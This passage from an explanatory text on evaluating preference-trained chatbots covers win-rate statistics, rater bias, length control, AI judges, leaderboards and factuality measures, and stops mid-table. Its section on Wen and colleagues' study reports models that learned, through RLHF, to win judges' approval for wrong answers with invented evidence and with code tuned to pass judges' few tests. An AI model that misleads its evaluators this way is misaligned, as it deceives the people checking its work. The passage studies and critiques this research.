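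InstructGPT's 73.4% nearly meets this standard. The supervised baseline was trained for 16 passes through the demonstrations, and the researchers picked the version that their reward model scored highest. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning started from a different supervised model, which was trained for two passes with some pretraining text mixed in. The researchers chose that starting point because it helped the later training. The 73.4% therefore includes the effect of some differences in supervised training, and the published results don't show how large that effect is.

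Models being compared can have small, unintended differences. Stiennon and colleagues reported that they had accidentally stored their supervised models' parameters at lower numerical precision than those of their feedback-trained models. They estimated that correcting this would have helped the supervised models less than a 20% increase in size would, which was too little to explain their results.

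To find out whether the comparisons were worth their cost, the developer also needs a third model, trained on extra demonstrations that cost the same.

### How many comparisons are enough

A win rate from a sample is an estimate. For a win rate $p$ from $n$ independent comparisons without ties, the usual 95% interval is approximately

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a new model wins 55% of 400 comparisons, the standard error is about 0.025, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 50% to 60%. The new model might be clearly better or no better at all. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many comparisons, so 1,600 would narrow it to about 53% to 57% at the same win rate. With 100, it would run from about 45% to 65%.

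Papers define their error bars differently. Ouyang and colleagues show 95% confidence intervals, while Stiennon and colleagues show one standard error in their summarisation results, which makes the bars about half as wide. A reader who misses this will think those results are more precise than they are.

The formula also assumes that the comparisons are independent. If the 400 comparisons come from only 100 prompts, with four judgements each, a model that is strong on the subject of one prompt may win all four of its judgements. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of judgements per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. With $m = 4$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the 400 comparisons give only as much information as 160 independent ones, and the interval around 55% widens to about 47% to 63%. Adding prompts usually narrows the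 interval more than adding judgements of the same prompts.

Measuring rare faults takes even larger samples. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1% of its answers, a sample of 400 will contain about four cases. If a new version has two, it may be safer, or the difference may be due to chance. Even a sample of 400 with no cases is compatible with a true rate of about 0.7%, which would mean about 7,000 dangerous answers a day for a service that gives a million.

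Developers can also mislead themselves by testing many versions. Suppose a company trains ten versions that are all exactly as good as the old model, compares each with the old model 400 times and announces the best result. On average, that result will be a win rate of about 54%. The company can avoid this by choosing a version, then testing it again on fresh prompts and reporting the new result.

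### What it means when raters disagree

InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, while coin flips would agree 50% of the time. A simple model helps to interpret the figure. Suppose every pair contains one answer that is really better, and each judge independently finds it with probability $q$. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{agreement} = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

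An agreement rate of 73% then means that each judge is right about 84% of the time. With such judges, a model that gave the better answer to every prompt would have a win rate of only 84%. A model that was better on 70% of prompts would have a win rate of about 64%. Random mistakes by judges pull win rates towards 50%, so they shrink real differences without creating false ones.

Real disagreement is also more common when the two answers are close in quality. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other only about 65% of the time when comparing two summaries by the same feedback-trained model, but about 80% of the time on easier pairs that included a Reddit user's summary. A developer testing a small change to a good model should therefore expect more disagreement and plan for a larger sample.

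Some disagreement reflects differences in taste. If half the users want brief answers and half want detailed ones, a win rate of 50% may hide two groups with strong, opposite preferences. Reporting results by type of user or request can reveal the split.

High agreement among judges doesn't show that they are right, because judges who all trust a confident tone will make the same mistakes.

### What overall scores miss

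In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) investigated which errors affect people's overall judgements of a text. They collected 900 texts in which four language models and human writers summarised news articles, described Amazon products or answered how-to questions. One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten types of error, and a separate group scored its overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

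Four of the error types concerned the text's content: factual errors, misrepresenting information in the request, self-contradiction and harmful or offensive material. Three concerned the writing: bad grammar or spelling, repetition and ignoring the requested format or length. The others were going off topic, refusing a reasonable request and overstepping a chatbot's role, for example by offering to make a phone call.

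The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Six of the ten types had a measurable effect. Refusals had the largest, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request had much smaller effects. The other four types each occurred in fewer than 1% of the texts, so the experiment can't show that people would overlook errors such as harmful advice.

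Raters may give factual errors little weight because they don't mind them, or because they don't notice them. A second experiment suggests that they miss many. Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make five models write in different styles, including an assertive one and a cautious one. Crowdworkers checked 1,500 of the resulting texts, and the researchers carefully checked 300 themselves. After leaving out refusals, they compared the shares of texts in which each group found factual errors:

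| Style | Found by crowdworkers | Found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive texts, where the researchers found the most. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and made fewer claims, which may be why they contained fewer errors. The researchers checked 300 texts across five styles, or about 60 per style, so a rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 10 points. They were also checking their own hypothesis. Still, the two groups' error rates move in opposite directions, and the gap between them is more than four times as large for assertive texts as for cautious ones.

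Assertive texts also received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This is a risk for RLHF because a reward model trained on such scores could teach a chatbot to sound more assertive. Hosking and colleagues found possible evidence of this in Llama 2 13B Chat, an RLHF-trained model from Meta, which sounded more assertive than other models with similar quality scores. They call the evidence preliminary because the models also differed in pretraining.

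Crowdworkers also had trouble keeping the ten questions separate. When the researchers showed them an answer to a different request, they marked it as having more factual errors and contradictions, even though an irrelevant answer is not necessarily less true. It was as if a bad first impression had affected the other labels. Detailed error labels are therefore less independent than they appear.

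### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

If judges miss errors in confident text, a model trained on their approval might learn to exploit this. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model answered a two-choice question about a long story and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a short program to solve a problem.

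The researchers started with two supervised models of about 7 billion parameters and trained them further with PPO, using three different rewards. For the story questions, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they imitated human feedback instead. People in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests.

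People then judged the answers without knowing which version of the model had written them. For the stories, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question, with the story in front of them. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. Each task had a sample of 250 questions.

Approval rose in all three settings, by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. To measure false approval, the researchers took the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training and counted how often people accepted the wrong answer.

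| Task and reward | False approval before | False approval after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The judges had not become lazier, since they used the full three minutes on the stories in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the later programs, 558 seconds against 540. As a further check, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for actual correctness. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards were the cause.

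After the extra training, the wrong arguments were more persuasive. Earlier, a model might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other, and readers noticed. Now its arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence, including made-up statistics, was more convincing. Its programs also became harder to read, so people relied more on running a few tests. In one case, the program written after the extra training passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The program written before it passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the judge's first test.

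### Objections to the set-up

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that major bugs in the training code may explain much of this result. They had planned to build on the experiment and noticed that the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training code cut each one to fewer than 500. What remained was usually not enough to determine the right answer. The reward models were given only the question, the two options and the argument, without any of the story, so they could not penalise an invented quotation. In the programming task, the training code truncated about 30% of the problem descriptions. Chandna and colleagues point out that the original paper mentions none of this and presents its training as standard practice.

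Chandna and colleagues then reran the experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward. They used a newer model that could read longer texts, had it reason before answering, and gave the full story to both it and the reward model. Accuracy now rose along with the reward. When they removed the full stories, accuracy dropped sharply, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the newer model or the reasoning step must account for part of the difference. They did not repeat the human study, and they corrected only one of the three settings.

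Wen and colleagues reply that popular training software often cuts texts short, and that they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. They still regard the misleading behaviour as unintended.

The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, because a competent developer would normally give the model the text it has to answer questions about. It does not change the finding about the human judges, who had the full story, wanted the bonus and still accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers from the further-trained models. Higher approval from judges with three minutes per answer is weak evidence of higher accuracy, regardless of how the model became persuasive.

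### Length and style

Longer answers tend to win comparisons. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, scores rose with length until repetition became a problem. Reward models can favor length more than people do. Stiennon and colleagues had people improve summaries with small edits. When an edit shortened the summary, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

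The feedback-trained models in that study had learned to write longer summaries, so the researchers estimated how they would have done at equal length. They fitted a logistic regression to the human comparisons, which has this form:

$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ preferred to } B)}{P(B \text{ preferred to } A)} = a_A - a_B + \lambda \ln\frac{\text{length}_A}{\text{length}_B}$$

Here $a_A$ and $a_B$ stand for the quality of the two models apart from length, and $\lambda$ for the strength of the judges' preference for longer text. After the regression estimates these values, setting the two lengths equal removes the last term and leaves a length-controlled win rate. Suppose model A wins 70% of the time, its summaries are 30% longer and $\lambda$ is 0.8. The left side is then 0.85, and length accounts for 0.21 of it. The remaining 0.64 corresponds to a win rate of about 65%.

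The actual correction was about the same size. It lowered the feedback-trained models' scores against the Reddit users' summaries by about 5 points, leaving the larger model at about 65%. Length explained only about a third of the larger model's lead over the supervised model of the same size.

Correcting for length works only if the two models' lengths overlap. Stiennon and colleagues could not use it to compare their models directly with ones trained on news articles, because those models' summaries were about twice as long. It can also overcorrect, since a longer summary may win because it includes an important fact. Setting the same length limit for both models in advance avoids some of these problems. Neither method controls for headings, bullet points, flattery or a confident tone.

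### AI judges and public leaderboards

Developers now use AI judges throughout training and testing, largely because human judgements are slow and expensive. But a large sample does not make a biased judge reliable. With 100,000 AI judgements, the 95% interval around a win rate of 55% is only about 0.3 percentage points either way, but that interval doesn't measure whether people would agree with the judge. When GPT-4o chose a chatty model over one that solved three times as many mathematics problems, more judgements would only have made the wrong result look more certain.

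Many AI judges favour the answer they read first. Evaluators can run each pair in both orders and count a win only when the same answer wins twice. Judges may also favour text like their own, so the judge should come from a different model family than the models being compared. It should also differ from any judge that supplied rewards during training, because a model trained on a judge's rewards will score well with that judge.

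The best way to check an AI judge is to have people judge a few hundred of the same pairs. If the AI judge agrees with people about as often as they agree with one another, it can reasonably serve as an additional rater on that kind of prompt. Agreement is not enough for factual questions, because people and AI judges may accept the same confidently stated errors. For these questions, the judge should also be tested on responses whose accuracy is already known, including many that are well written but wrong.

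Public leaderboards gather human votes on a large scale. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, a user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed chatbots and votes for one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry formula, on a scale borrowed from chess. A model with a lead of $d$ points should win

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

of its comparisons. A lead of 100 points means a win rate of 64%, and a lead of 20 points only 53%. Several places on a leaderboard can therefore separate two models that most users could hardly tell apart.

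The prompts come from real users and keep changing, so they are harder to memorise than a fixed test. The votes are less dependable. Wen and colleagues note that such ratings often come from untrained, anonymous people who may spend only a minute on each, and that companies use them to train and advertise models as well as to evaluate them. If a company trains a model on these votes, the ranking it then quotes partly measures how well the model learned the voters' tastes.

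The version of a model on a leaderboard may differ from the one customers get. In April 2025 Meta advertised a high Chatbot Arena rating for an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation, but released a different version to the public. Since 2024, Chatbot Arena has offered rankings that adjust for length and formatting, using a regression like the one above. These adjustments make the ratings fairer, but a leaderboard still compares finished products, so it cannot show what preference training contributed.

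### What each remedy fixes

Asking raters to check for specific errors before they give an overall score can also help. Hosking and colleagues found that overall scores matched raters' error labels more closely when raters did this. Checking first makes raters pay more attention to facts, though they can still miss errors they have no way to check.

| Remedy | What it fixes | What can still go wrong |
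|---|---|---|
| Ablation from one supervised model | Credit for newer data, tools or pretraining | The judges may be biased. |
| A well-prompted rival | Easy wins over a model that misunderstood the task | The rival may differ in other ways. |
| More prompts | Chance results | A biased measure becomes precisely wrong. |
| Several raters per pair | Random mistakes | Raters may share the same bias. |
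| Error checklist before the overall score | Too little weight on factual errors | Raters may miss convincing errors. |
| Expert checks with sources and no time limit | Confident errors that quick judges accept | High costs may keep the sample small. |
| Length control | Credit for length alone | Tone and formatting can still sway judges. |
| AI judging in both orders | Preference for the first answer | The judge may favour its own style. |
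| A final test on fresh prompts | Lucky winners among many versions | Real users may ask different things. |

A retailer choosing between two models that write product descriptions could pick 400 products at random, have both models describe each one under the same length limit, and ask shoppers which description they prefer. Someone with the product records could then check 100 descriptions from each model for errors. Suppose the new model wins 58% of the comparisons, with a 95% interval of about 53% to 63%, but has errors in 9 of its 100 descriptions, against 4 for the old one. Shoppers probably prefer the new descriptions, but the difference in errors could be chance. The 95% interval for that difference runs from about 2 percentage points lower for the new model to 12 points higher, so the retailer should check several hundred more descriptions before trying the new model on customers.

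## Measuring factuality

A checker measures factuality by comparing a text with evidence about the world, which may be hard to find, out of date or wrong. Measuring faithfulness only requires comparing the text with the source it was meant to follow. A model can improve on one measure and not the other. For example, training a chatbot to stick to the article it is summarising may not improve its accuracy when someone asks, without providing an article, where a minor poet was born.

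### Checking a text against its source

The simplest measure of factuality is a yes-or-no label from a person. InstructGPT's labellers, for example, marked whether answers contained made-up content on "closed-domain" tasks, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt. This kind of label treats an invented middle name the same as an invented paragraph, and raters miss many errors in assertive text.

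Programs can also check faithfulness. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) sorts these programs into three types. Similarity metrics, such as ROUGE, measure how closely a summary resembles a reference or the source. Question-answering metrics turn the summary's key phrases into questions, have a model answer them from the source, and compare the answers with the summary. Entailment metrics use a model to judge whether one passage follows from another.

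Metrics based on question answering can catch factual errors that barely change word overlap. If an article reports that a company cut 40 jobs in Leeds but the summary gives the location as Leicester, the two texts yield different answers to "Where did the company cut jobs?" Question answering takes several models and a lot of computation, however, and even the best metrics of any type miss subtle errors and give some accurate summaries low scores.

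### Checking answers from memory

Short-answer tests use questions with known answers, such as the year two countries signed a treaty. A grader marks each response as correct, wrong or not attempted. Plain accuracy counts only the correct responses, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer.

A fairer rule gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining, and takes away $k$ points for a wrong one. If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score from answering is

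$$p - k(1-p)$$

which is above zero only when $p > k/(1+k)$. With no penalty, guessing always pays. With a penalty of 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 3, when it is more than 75% sure. A medical service might choose a higher penalty than a pub quiz app.

Long answers need a different method, because a biography may contain 30 facts, some of them wrong. An evaluator usually has one language model split the text into small claims. For example, "Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes" contains two claims. A search program then looks for evidence on each claim, and another model checks whether the evidence supports it. Each step can go wrong. The splitter may produce a claim such as "He moved there in 1950" that doesn't identify the person or place, and the search may miss the one page that confirms an obscure fact.

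The usual measure of factuality is the share of a text's claims that the evidence supports, which favours short answers. Suppose one chatbot writes a biography with 20 claims, 3 of them false, and another writes one with 6 claims, all true. The second biography scores higher, 100% to 85%, but gives the reader only 6 true claims instead of 17. Someone preparing a legal document might still want the second, while someone planning further research might prefer the first.

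One remedy, which Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, is to decide in advance how many true claims a reader wants. If that number is $K$ and the answer makes $N$ claims, of which $S$ are true, the score is

$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad P = \frac{S}{N}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right)$$

With $K = 20$, the longer biography scores 0.85 and the shorter one 0.46. With $K = 6$, the shorter one scores higher, 1.00 to 0.92. The ranking depends on $K$, so an evaluator should choose $K$ before seeing the results.

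Refusals can also distort factuality scores. A common version of the FActScore metric averages the share of supported claims over all prompts and counts a refusal as fully supported. A model that refuses half the prompts and gets 60% of its claims right on the others scores 80%. Readers therefore need the numbers of true claims, false claims and refusals.

### What InstructGPT's results show

Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT made up information in 21% of outputs on closed-domain tasks, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This is some of the best-known evidence that RLHF reduces hallucination, but InstructGPT had both supervised training and RLHF, while GPT-3 had neither.

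The supervised model made things up less often than either GPT-3 or InstructGPT. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced InstructGPT, includes a chart that combines results from models of different sizes. It gives rates of 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% for the supervised model and 17.2% for InstructGPT. Neither publication explains why one gives 21% for InstructGPT and the other 17.2%. By either figure, InstructGPT, which was trained on comparisons, made things up more than twice as often as the supervised model, which was trained only on demonstrations. Supervised training could therefore account for the whole improvement over GPT-3, and RLHF appears to have reversed part of it.

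The supervised model may have invented less because it wrote less. When labellers rated toxicity, its outputs were the least toxic but also the least preferred, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it sometimes gave very short or degenerate responses. They didn't publish a comparison of invented content at equal length. The measure also covers only summaries, questions about a supplied text and requests to extract information, which accounted for 8.7% of the customer prompts in the comparison set.

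Ouyang and colleagues measured truthfulness about the world with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as "Can coughing effectively stop a heart attack?" Graders judge whether an answer is both true and informative, because a model could avoid false answers by always replying "I have no comment". The researchers call the gains over GPT-3 in the human-graded results "small but significant", though the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Yet they write in the paper's introduction that InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3.

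Automatic grading of the largest models, in the paper's appendix, shows how much the result depended on the prompt. One prompt began with six example questions and answers, and another added an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain.

| Prompt and measure | GPT-3 | Supervised model | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only, true | 28.4% | 51.5% | 71.2% |
| Examples only, true and informative | 25.1% | 27.1% | 68.9% |
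| Examples and instruction, true | 43.8% | 85.2% | 61.0% |
| Examples and instruction, true and informative | 24.2% | 20.6% | 31.5% |

With the added instruction, the supervised model looks the most truthful, at 85.2%, but only 20.6% of its answers were both true and informative, because it mostly avoided errors by saying nothing useful. InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3 was large with the first prompt but shrank to about 7 points with the second. A version trained without the extra pretraining text did better on both prompts, scoring 75.2% and 58.8% for true and informative answers, so the extra text, which protected reading comprehension, may have made the model somewhat less truthful.

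InstructGPT could also answer as if a false premise were true. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, its answer was that "some experts" believe doing so helps the brain come out of its altered state. Ouyang and colleagues attributed this to the small number of prompts with false premises in the training data.

### How imitation could teach a model to invent

RLHF helped on TruthfulQA, where supervised training had mostly failed. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, offered a possible reason in an April 2023 talk, arguing that supervised training causes hallucination when the people writing the examples know things the model does not.

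Suppose a prompt asks about a small museum in Porto, and a labeller who used to work there writes a good answer that includes its founding date and its architect's name. If the model learned those facts in pretraining, the example teaches it how to present them. If it didn't, one example is a poor way to teach the facts, but it does teach the model that a good answer includes such details. The model then supplies a date and a name when asked about another museum, even if it has learned nothing about that museum. Conversely, a labeller who writes "I don't know" in response to a question the model could have answered teaches it to withhold information.

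Reinforcement learning could correct this because it scores the model's own answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 3, the model loses points on average when it guesses about unfamiliar museums and gains them when it answers about familiar ones. The model can learn to tell familiar museums from unfamiliar ones even though no labeller knows which facts it learned in pretraining.

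For RLHF to improve factuality, the chatbot's internal state must differ between facts it has learned and facts it is guessing, and the reward must detect false answers. Ordinary comparisons often don't detect them, because they don't record why an answer lost. A reward model may also contain no more information about the subject than the chatbot does, and Meta's reward model for predicting users' reactions judged facts poorly.

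Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested the first half of the argument. They took answers from a public collection of crowd-written conversations, split them into claims and used questions to find out which claims a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model had already learned. They then trained copies of the model on answers in which it had already learned all, half or none of the factual claims. All copies were trained on the same prompts, 1,777 with answers and 302 with refusals.

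The researchers asked each copy for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia.

| Known claims in the training answers | Claims supported | Number of supported claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 51.8% | 2,679 | 214 |
| Half | 39.5% | 4,268 | 13 |
| None | 39.1% | 3,680 | 4 |

Training on known facts made the answers more reliable, as expected from the argument. All three copies were trained on equal numbers of refusals, but only the copy trained on known facts learned to refuse often, perhaps because its other examples never rewarded it for stating things it did not know. The copies trained on answers with half or none of the claims known had similar results, which suggests that a moderate amount of unfamiliar material may cause most of the loss of reliability. The answers with no known claims were also shorter, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled.

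The argument also helps explain InstructGPT's mixed results. On closed-domain tasks the facts are in the prompt, so a labeller who writes a faithful summary does not teach the model to make up facts. Supervised training did very well on these tasks but poorly on TruthfulQA, where the model had to answer from memory. The argument fits this result only loosely, though, because TruthfulQA tests popular myths more than obscure facts.

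### Calibration before and after RLHF

Whether a model can tell knowledge from guesswork is partly a question of calibration. A model is well calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives a probability of 80%, about 80% are correct. Evaluators sort answers into groups by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

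Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, $N$ is the total number of answers, and the other terms are the group's share of correct answers and its average confidence. A model can be well calibrated without knowing much. For example, a model that assigns a 50% probability to each side of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated but is right only half the time.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the source people usually cite, gives GPT-4's calibration error (the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy) on a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The error rose from 0.007 in the pretrained model to 0.074 after post-training with RLHF.

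The training objective suggests how this can happen. The best possible model under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose a pretrained model gives option A 60% and option B 40%, and these probabilities match how often each is correct. If the reward model scores A higher by 0.2 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds in favour of A grow by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, and its probability rises to about 92%. The model has become more confident without learning anything new about the question, so its probabilities no longer match how often it is right.

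In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues asked RLHF-trained models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, to state their confidence in words or numbers. These stated confidences were usually better calibrated than the models' token probabilities, often with about half the calibration error. But stated confidence can also be distorted. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), Leng, Huang and colleagues found that reward models tended to favour answers with high stated confidence, whatever their quality.

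A suitable reward can train calibration directly. *Beyond Binary Rewards*, by Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), has a model give both an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. The reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% costs 0.24 on average, while stating 100% costs 0.40, so honest confidence earns the most. This method improved calibration without lowering accuracy. It needs questions whose answers a program can check, so it says little about rewards built from human preferences. GPT-4's result shows what one training process did in 2023, and other ways of choosing the reward can have the opposite effect.

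### Tests that reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers may unintentionally train a model to guess, because the tests they want it to do well on give no credit for abstaining.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces some factual errors to pretraining. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the paper's analysis predicts that a base model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong when it answers. Later training could teach the model to abstain on those questions. But most influential tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

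OpenAI illustrated the effect with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

On a leaderboard that counts only correct answers, o4-mini comes first, though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers as the model it was compared with. Kalai and colleagues propose changing how the main tests are scored, because adding more hallucination tests would have little influence while the main tests still rewarded guessing. They want each question to state the penalty for a wrong answer, which determines how confident a model should be before it answers.

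The argument explains why developers have an incentive to leave guessing in place, but it does not measure how much hallucination results. Test scores are also not the only reason to guess, since many users would rather have a probable answer than none, and raters penalise refusals heavily. A company that rewarded abstention strongly enough to satisfy a doctor might lose customers who want ideas for a quiz. Stating the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt would let one model serve both, provided it had learned to adjust how confident it must be before answering.

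### Training on overall preferences

Ordinary preference training does not reliably improve faithfulness or factuality. Ye and colleagues compared summarisers of Reddit posts before and after RLHF based on people's overall preferences. They also tested their own method, which needs no human labels. A model writes two nearly identical summaries, and two automatic metrics rank them by faithfulness. The pair is used for DPO training only if both metrics give the same ranking, which excluded about 27% to 31% of pairs on this dataset.

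They tested the results with AlignScore, a different metric that estimates how well the source supports a summary, on a scale up to 100.

| Model | Before preference training | RLHF on overall preferences | DPO on faithfulness metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 84.9 | 73.1 | 94.2 |
| GPT-J | 89.6 | 81.5 | 93.8 |
| LLaMA 3.2 | 91.4 | 90.2 | 93.5 |

RLHF lowered the scores of all three models. On a second metric, FactCC, scores also fell for BART and LLaMA but rose slightly for GPT-J. Meta had already trained LLaMA with RLHF before the experiment, so its results show the effect of a further round.

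When ChatGPT judged overall quality, summaries from Ye and colleagues' models, which were trained for faithfulness, won only 39% to 43% of comparisons with the RLHF versions. ChatGPT tended to rate more detailed summaries higher, and the models trained for faithfulness had learned to leave out details they might get wrong. Choosing a model by win rate would have meant choosing the less faithful one in every case.

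In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) trained seven chatbots of 1 to 14 billion parameters with standard DPO, and the hallucination rate on general prompts rose in five of them. They blame preference pairs in which the judge chose a fluent answer over a true one. For the question "What is the capital of Australia?", for example, a judge might prefer "Sydney, its largest and most iconic city" to "Canberra".

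### Training on factuality

One remedy is to choose the training pairs by accuracy. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues did this without human labels. They had a 7-billion-parameter Llama model write several answers to each prompt, scored the claims in each answer, and trained the model with DPO to prefer the more accurate answers. One version scored claims by checking them against Wikipedia, and another used the model's own confidence, so it needed no reference text. Compared with Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, the method reduced the factual error rate by 58% on biographies and 40% on medical questions.

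*FLAME* (2024), by Lin and colleagues, replaces the human-written demonstrations for prompts that ask for facts with answers from the pretrained model, which should contain only information that model has already learned. It then adds factuality to the preference training. Lin and colleagues reported more accurate answers with no loss in following instructions. When Becker and colleagues tried the first step alone on their own data, 34.0% of the claims in the model's biographies were supported, compared with 36.0% after ordinary supervised training. A model's own answers can contain false statements, and training on them may reinforce the errors.

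*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, hallucinated more in long factual answers than comparable non-reasoning models. Rewarding accuracy alone would have encouraged the models to write very little, so the researchers combined rewards for the share of claims that were true, the amount of detail and the relevance of the answer. Across six tests, the hallucination rate fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points while the amount of detail rose by 23%, so the model did not improve simply by saying less.

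The method of Chaduvula and colleagues, F-DPO, makes two changes to standard DPO. Each answer in the training data first gets a label, 0 for factual or 1 for hallucinated. If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, the program swaps them. The second change is to the loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\ln\sigma\big(s_\phi(x,y_w) - s_\phi(x,y_l) - \beta\lambda\,\Delta h\big)\Big]$$

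The scores $s_\phi$ are the same as in standard DPO. After any swap, $\Delta h$ is 1 if only the rejected answer is hallucinated and 0 if both answers have the same label. $\lambda$ sets how far ahead the factual answer must be. Suppose $\beta\lambda$ is 2 and the model scores the factual answer 1 point higher. The loss is 0.31 under standard DPO but 1.31 under F-DPO, so F-DPO training pushes much harder to widen the gap. When both answers have the same label, the two methods give the same loss.

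The largest fall in the hallucination rate was on Qwen3-8B:

| Model | Before | Standard DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.424 | 0.302 | 0.084 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.258 | 0.290 | 0.154 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.182 | 0.238 | 0.082 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.072 | 0.080 | 0.008 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.098 | 0.142 | 0.116 |

F-DPO produced a lower hallucination rate than standard DPO on all seven models, and a lower rate than the original model on all but Gemma-2-2B. The hallucination rate is the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factual reliability. GPT-4o-mini had labelled the training data too, which may have inflated the gain. But Qwen2.5-14B also improved on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which GPT-4o-mini did not judge, with accuracy rising from 50.0% to 58.5%. Helpfulness fell slightly for Qwen3-8B.

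These studies are good evidence that preference training can reduce false statements when the preferences are about facts. But most of the labels came from search programs and AI judges, so the studies give little support to the idea that asking people which answer they like will make a chatbot more accurate.

### Gains that come from saying less

A model can make fewer errors by making fewer claims. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe a clear case of this at Meta in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*. They trained models to decide whether a post broke a policy and to explain the decision. The reward depended on the final yes-or-no decision. The measured rate of factual errors in the explanations fell during training.

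The explanations had also shrunk from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Liu and colleagues concluded that this largely explained the apparent improvement, because a short explanation has fewer statements to get wrong. The models were no better at basing their reasoning on the post and the policy. Explanations from models that had supervised training first kept their structure, but their rate of factual errors rose as the models invented plausible reasons for the right label.

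The researchers then added rewards for keeping to a target length and for sound reasoning, as judged against a rubric. With both, one model's F1 score, which combines the share of violations it caught with the share of its flags that were correct, rose from 0.49 to 0.61. What the researchers called factuality was mostly agreement with the policy in the prompt, which is closer to faithfulness. The lesson about length still applies to chatbots, although these models were classifiers and the original reward came from known labels, not human preferences.

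Refusals can produce a similar effect. Becker and colleagues tested OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers have published a version from each stage of training. On the 500 biographies, its FActScore more than doubled:

| Stage | FActScore | Refusals | Claims supported, biographies | Claims supported, broader test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
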